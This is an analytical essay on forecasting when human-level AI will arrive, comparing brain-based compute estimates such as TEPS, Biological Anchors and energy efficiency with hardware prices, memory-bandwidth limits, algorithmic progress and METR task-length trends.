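In 2015, AI Impacts applied the same method to TEPS. A billion TEPS then cost about $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain's estimated 0.18–6.4×10^14 TEPS would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. For comparison, supercomputers cost about $2,000 to $40,000 an hour when AI Impacts spread their prices over three years, and the highest-paid chief executives earned about $12,000 an hour.

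AI Impacts guessed that the price of TEPS falls tenfold every four years. For the brain's TEPS to cost $100 an hour, the price had to fall 47-fold under the low estimate of the brain's TEPS and 1,700-fold under the high one. At the guessed rate, that would take 4 × log₁₀(47) ≈ 7 years or 4 × log₁₀(1,700) ≈ 13 years. AI Impacts rounded the range to seven to fourteen years, or about 2022 to 2029.

The largest machines have reached the brain's range. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku held the record in June 2025 with about 2×10^14 TEPS, according to RIKEN (2025), the research institute that runs it. In November, NVIDIA announced 4.1×10^14 TEPS from 8,192 H100 GPUs in a Dallas data centre. This is NVIDIA's own claim, but it is consistent with RIKEN's *Results of the World Supercomputer Rankings for “Fugaku” (November 2025)* (2025), which reports that Fugaku had dropped to second place.

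The price has fallen much less than AI Impacts expected. Each H100 in the record run contributed about 5×10^10 TEPS. The table assumes that smaller and larger groups of H100s would do equally well per chip, and that one H100 rents for $2 an hour. The $2 figure is only an illustration, and is about a third of the hourly price per chip for newer B200s, based on Macrocosmos AI's figure of $50 an hour for eight.

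| | Low estimate of the brain | High estimate of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| TEPS | 1.8×10^13 | 6.4×10^14 |
| Cost per hour in 2015 | $4,700 | $170,000 |
| H100s needed | 360 | 12,800 |
| Cost per hour at $2 for each H100 | $720 | $25,600 |
| H100 rental price that would bring the cost to $100 an hour | 28 cents | 0.8 cents |

At a rental price of $2 an hour, a billion TEPS costs 4 cents an hour, about 6.5 times less than in 2015. On AI Impacts's trend, it would have become more than 500 times cheaper in the eleven years between the two benchmark results. Rental prices include the owner's profit, and AI Impacts used purchase prices for at least some of its comparisons, but these differences could explain only a small part of the gap. The forecast for the low estimate therefore seems to have failed already, and the forecast for the high estimate would need an improbable fall in price by 2029.

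Software can still change the price considerably. On the Graph500 list where Fugaku held its June record, 512 machines with H100s at the Dallas data centre reached 1.27×10^14 TEPS. The November run got about 60% more from each machine, on a graph twice as large. NVIDIA attributes the gain to software that lets the GPUs send each other messages without going through ordinary processors.

Machines can be much more energy-efficient on small graphs. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025), a ranking by energy efficiency, includes a single machine that reached 1.8×10^12 TEPS on 83 watts. Ten such machines would match the low estimate for the brain using less than a kilowatt. But that machine's graph had 67 million points, while NVIDIA's had 2.2 trillion, so it didn't have to send messages across a data centre.

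The low estimate in the table leaves out the memory needed to store synapses. The 360 H100s have 29 terabytes of memory, but storing one byte for each of 1.8×10^14 synapses takes 180 terabytes, which would require 2,250 H100s. At $2 an hour each, those would cost $4,500 an hour, about the same as AI Impacts's low figure for 2015.

Language models have become useful despite the high price of TEPS. They multiply dense matrices and seldom follow scattered links, so the price of TEPS is a poor guide to the cost of running them. That price matters more for a machine that copies the brain's sparse wiring.

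### From running a brain to training one

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked when people could afford to train a brain-sized model, rather than when they could afford to run one. This partly answers the objection about software, because training turns arithmetic and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand. Training also takes far more arithmetic than running the trained model once. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played about 5 million games of Go during training.

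According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, Cotra started with an estimate of how much computation the brain does. She then estimated how much arithmetic it would take to train a neural network of that size with 2020 methods, and lowered this figure for later years to allow for better algorithms. She compared the result with how much arithmetic developers would be able to buy each year.

A simplified version of the training estimate is

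training operations = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per lesson × number of lessons.

A lesson here is one attempt from which the model gets useful feedback. Suppose a model runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^12 lessons. Training takes 10^27 operations if each lesson takes a second, as when the model predicts what comes next, but nearly 10^32 if each lesson takes a day because the model has to wait that long to find out whether a plan worked.

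People evidently learn from fewer examples than AI models do. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s has done about 10^24 operations. Training Grok 4 took roughly 500 times as many, by Epoch AI's estimate. Cotra didn't know which biological comparison was right for estimating the computation needed to train human-level AI, so she took a weighted average of several. The largest of these "biological anchors" was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution.

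Her model, like Carlsmith's, counted only operations. Communication would enter the calculation through utilization, because

chip-hours = training operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization).

If chips spend half their time waiting for data, the developer needs twice as many chip-hours, which raises the cost of a training run but doesn't prevent it. A communication limit could stop growth altogether only if a run became so large that extra chips no longer shortened it.

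The length of the lessons largely determines whether communication limits training. A run of 10^27 operations is below even the pessimistic estimate of where data movement starts to reduce utilization, 2×10^28. A run of 10^32 is above the latency limit of 2×10^31 for a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens. Larger batches would raise that limit, but with day-long lessons, each piece of feedback would also take a long time to arrive. People who expect AGI to need long lessons therefore have more reason to worry about communication.

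### How Cotra's forecast fared

Cotra's median date for AGI was in the early 2050s, and two years later she moved it up to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that her basic approach has held up well but that she badly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve.

He relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later data. Crox also examined Tom Davidson's updated version of her model. Both models expected effective compute, which is the arithmetic available for training multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data, it grew 10.7-fold a year. Arithmetic alone grew 3.6-fold, and better algorithms tripled its effectiveness each year. Cotra had expected an algorithmic gain of only about 30%.

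Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the arithmetic needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because training one would be a broader task with no simple benchmark to optimize. But Alexander cites later research that found algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy improvements remain.

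The formula for the wait shows how much this mattered. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in her model as a factor of about 10^12. The table shows how long growth by that factor would take from 2020 at a constant rate.

| Assumption about growth | Effective compute, growth a year | Years for a 10^12-fold increase | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | about 2042 |
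| The same, with Hernandez and Brown's rate for algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 | about 2038 |
| The same, with Epoch AI's rate for algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 | about 2033 |
| All of Epoch AI's rates | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | about 2032 |

This is too simple to reproduce Cotra's own median, but its results are close to the full model's. Davidson's version had a median of 2043, and Crox got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's figures into it. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the change.

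Alexander says that 2030 matches current opinion, but this is weak support because current opinion could be wrong too. Epoch AI's data show how fast the inputs grew, not whether Cotra's estimate of the requirement was right. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that she got it seriously wrong.

Her evidence for the requirement was thin. She guessed that AI algorithms were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph points out that she based this estimate partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons had little to do with AI and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

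The model also gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as people now commonly expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, blamed this partly on the model's use of single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. If Cotra had used ranges instead, she would have found more ways for AGI to arrive early, and perhaps seen which assumptions mattered most.

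### How much does an error in the requirement matter?

Suppose a forecaster discovers that human-level AI needs k times as much of a resource as previously thought. By the formula for the wait, the date moves back by

[ln(kQ ÷ R) − ln(Q ÷ R)] ÷ ln g = ln k ÷ ln g years.

The delay doesn't depend on how far away the original date was. The table gives the delay for three sizes of error. For a brain model that reads each synapse once per update, supplying enough memory bandwidth takes 250 times as many chips as doing the arithmetic. The factor of 10,000 is the width of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

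| Resource | Growth a year | Tenfold error | 250-fold error | 10,000-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 13.8 years | 23 years |
| TEPS per dollar, as AI Impacts expected | 1.78-fold | 4 years | 9.6 years | 16 years |
| Training compute, at the top of Epoch AI's range | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 3.4 years | 5.7 years |
| Effective compute | 10.7-fold | 1 year | 2.3 years | 3.9 years |

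A 250-fold error therefore moves the date by about 14 years for someone waiting for cheaper chips, but by only two or three years if training budgets keep growing and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Cotra's rough comparison with kidneys and leaves may have done less harm than her rate for algorithms, because an error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away the target is. At a given growth rate, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by the same number of years however distant the target.

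But the delay has to be calculated from the growth rate of the scarce resource. By Patel and Singh's rough prices, memory bandwidth per dollar rose only about 1.4-fold in the four or five years between the A100 and the B200, or about 8% a year. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of bandwidth would take 30 years to overcome. The total bandwidth of AI chips has grown much faster, by 4.1-fold a year, mostly because companies bought more chips. At that rate, the same shortage would take 1.6 years to overcome.

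So if communication is the limit, the date depends heavily on how long spending can keep rising. The fast rates in the table also depend on spending. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow at most about 4.5-fold a year, even if algorithms kept improving threefold a year. That improvement might slow too, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

### Does the brain's efficiency limit AI?

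In *Brain efficiency*, Jacob Cannell draws a different conclusion from the energy needed for communication, about how quickly AI could improve beyond human level. If the brain used a million times more energy than physics requires, hardware could keep improving for about two decades after matching the brain's efficiency, and AI might speed this up. If the brain is already close to the physical limit, little room for improvement will remain once hardware matches it, so progress beyond human level would be slower.

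Cannell estimated that sending a bit reliably along any ordinary wire takes at least about 100 femtojoules per millimetre. This is reasonable, since Dally's numbers for real chips work out to about 30. Cannell calculates that at this limit the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt, and its synapses about the same. He puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts, so he thinks it is within a factor of ten or so of the best possible efficiency for its size.

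The estimate for synapses is less secure than the one for wires. It assumes that the more precise synapses do the equivalent of an eight-bit multiplication, and much lower precision would need far less energy. Cannell also leaves out software efficiency. A program that needs fewer operations to solve the same problem could outperform the brain even on hardware that uses more energy per operation.

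Cannell's comparison with GPUs shows how much energy moving data can take. Suppose a brain-sized network stores 10^15 bits in memory three centimetres from the arithmetic units. Reading them all once takes about 3 kilojoules, so doing so 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over such distances, which he estimates is about 10,000 times more efficient.

Critics of the essay reply that energy efficiency is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because a useful system need not be as efficient as the brain and developers can use more energy. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, 300 kilowatts costs $30 an hour. At Dally's figure of 20 picojoules a bit, the electricity would cost about $200 an hour. Hundreds of copies could share the same reads, which would cut the cost for each to a dollar an hour or less.

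The critics are right about the date of the first human-level system, but energy matters more for how many such systems can run afterwards. A one-gigawatt data centre could power the data movement for only about 3,300 of these networks if each had learned different things and so needed its own weights. Running millions of them would require many more power stations or hardware that moves less data.

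Cannell also argues that AI on conventional hardware won't think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware, because the memory needed for such a large network can't be read quickly. This describes chips with HBM well. A Rubin GPU takes 15 milliseconds to read all its memory, so it can't update every weight it holds more than 67 times a second. But a Cerebras WSE-3 takes only 2.1 microseconds. About 2,300 of these wafer-sized chips could hold a byte for each of 10^14 synapses, and their memory bandwidth would allow hundreds of thousands of updates a second. Such a system looks expensive, and delays between the chips would keep it well below that rate, but it would probably still be faster than a brain.

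### Is AGI by 2043 too expensive?

The most pessimistic forecast based partly on hardware comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and estimate a 0.4% chance that it will exist by 2043. They get this figure by multiplying the probabilities of ten events, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened.

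| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
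| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign their lowest probability, 16%, to the cost of running AGI falling far enough. They estimate that the brain does 10^20–10^21 FLOP/s and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expect hardware to improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years, and at that rate closing the gap would take more than 37 years. The probability is not close to zero because they allow for AGI needing much less computation than the brain, as well as much more.

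If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, their figure for the brain is at least 100,000 times too high. That alone would remove the gap in arithmetic, but memory would still cost a lot. A brain model that updates every synapse 100 times a second, as in the earlier example, needs 1,250 example chips for memory bandwidth. At the B200 price of about $6.25 an hour, those chips would cost about $7,800 an hour. If 250 copies shared them, each copy would cost about $31 an hour, close to the $25 limit. A copy that had to learn on the job couldn't share its synapses, so it might cost far more.

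Hardware cost is also only part of the argument. If running AGI for under $25 an hour were certain, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to 2.5%. If the growth in chips and power were certain too, it would rise to about 5.4%. The remaining doubts concern software, robots and politics, and faster memory would do little to resolve them.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low result. They say they avoided the usual mistake of treating the events as independent. But if each of the ten events were a third less likely to fail than they think, the chance would be about 4.9%, roughly twelve times their estimate. The judges of the contest they entered put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

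The forecast is also less pessimistic than it sounds, because their definition excludes superhuman AI that is too expensive for most jobs and AI that does all office work but can't control a robot. They thought "stunning advancements" in AI were likely by 2043. A forecast of AI that can do most research could give a much earlier date without contradicting theirs.

### What current forecasts measure

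Alexander describes current forecasts as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and says the later dates come mostly from people who think today's methods will fail. This is his impression of the debate, not a survey. Forecasters now pay less attention to the brain and more to what AI systems can do.

One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes these estimates. In February 2026, Alexander wrote that AI systems could handle tasks lasting hours and were about to reach a full day. METR has since estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but says it can't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

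A trend in task length can be used to forecast a date in the same way as a trend in hardware. According to Alexander, the forecasting group AI Futures guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development once its horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. If that means between 120 and 500 hours of work, and the horizon doubles every four months, close to the group's own recent estimate, then growing from 16 hours to 120 takes about a year, and reaching 500 takes about 20 months. The fourfold uncertainty about the required horizon therefore changes the date by only about eight months.

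This precision is misleading, because nobody knows whether METR's tasks resemble real research. Alexander notes that the horizon needed in practice could be very different when measured on METR's scale. The trend could also slow. If the horizon doubled only once a year, the same growth would take three to five years.

Task length doesn't depend on estimates of the brain's FLOP/s or TEPS, so errors in those estimates don't affect it directly. The trend already includes the effects of past communication limits, since developers made all of this progress on chips that spent much of their time waiting for data. Communication would change the forecast only if it became a bigger or smaller obstacle than before.

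Other forecasts focus on how much AI speeds up research. Davidson's model added this feedback to Cotra's and moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Bandwidth matters here in several ways, including its effect on how fast each copy of an AI runs. Suppose a research problem takes a million tokens of reasoning. One copy needs about seven hours at 40 tokens a second, the speed the example chip gives each of many users. It needs about nine minutes at 1,830 tokens a second, with 128 chips working on a single copy.

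Those 128 chips could instead run about 7,900 slower copies. That is better for work that divides into many independent problems, such as testing thousands of small changes to a program, but it helps less when each idea depends on the result of the last. A forecast based only on the number of copies, or only on their speed, can therefore be wrong about how much research the chips will do.

Experiments limit the gains from both faster thinking and more copies. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, AI that thinks 46 times as fast makes research less than twice as fast. Running more copies of the AI doesn't help if they all have to wait for the same chips.

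The resource that limits these experiments depends on what the researchers are testing. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, the example chip takes about eleven times as long to generate text for reinforcement learning as to learn from it. Doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would allow about 4% more of these experiments, while doubling its memory bandwidth would allow about 85% more. For experiments that train on existing text, faster arithmetic would usually help more, as long as the links between chips were fast enough.
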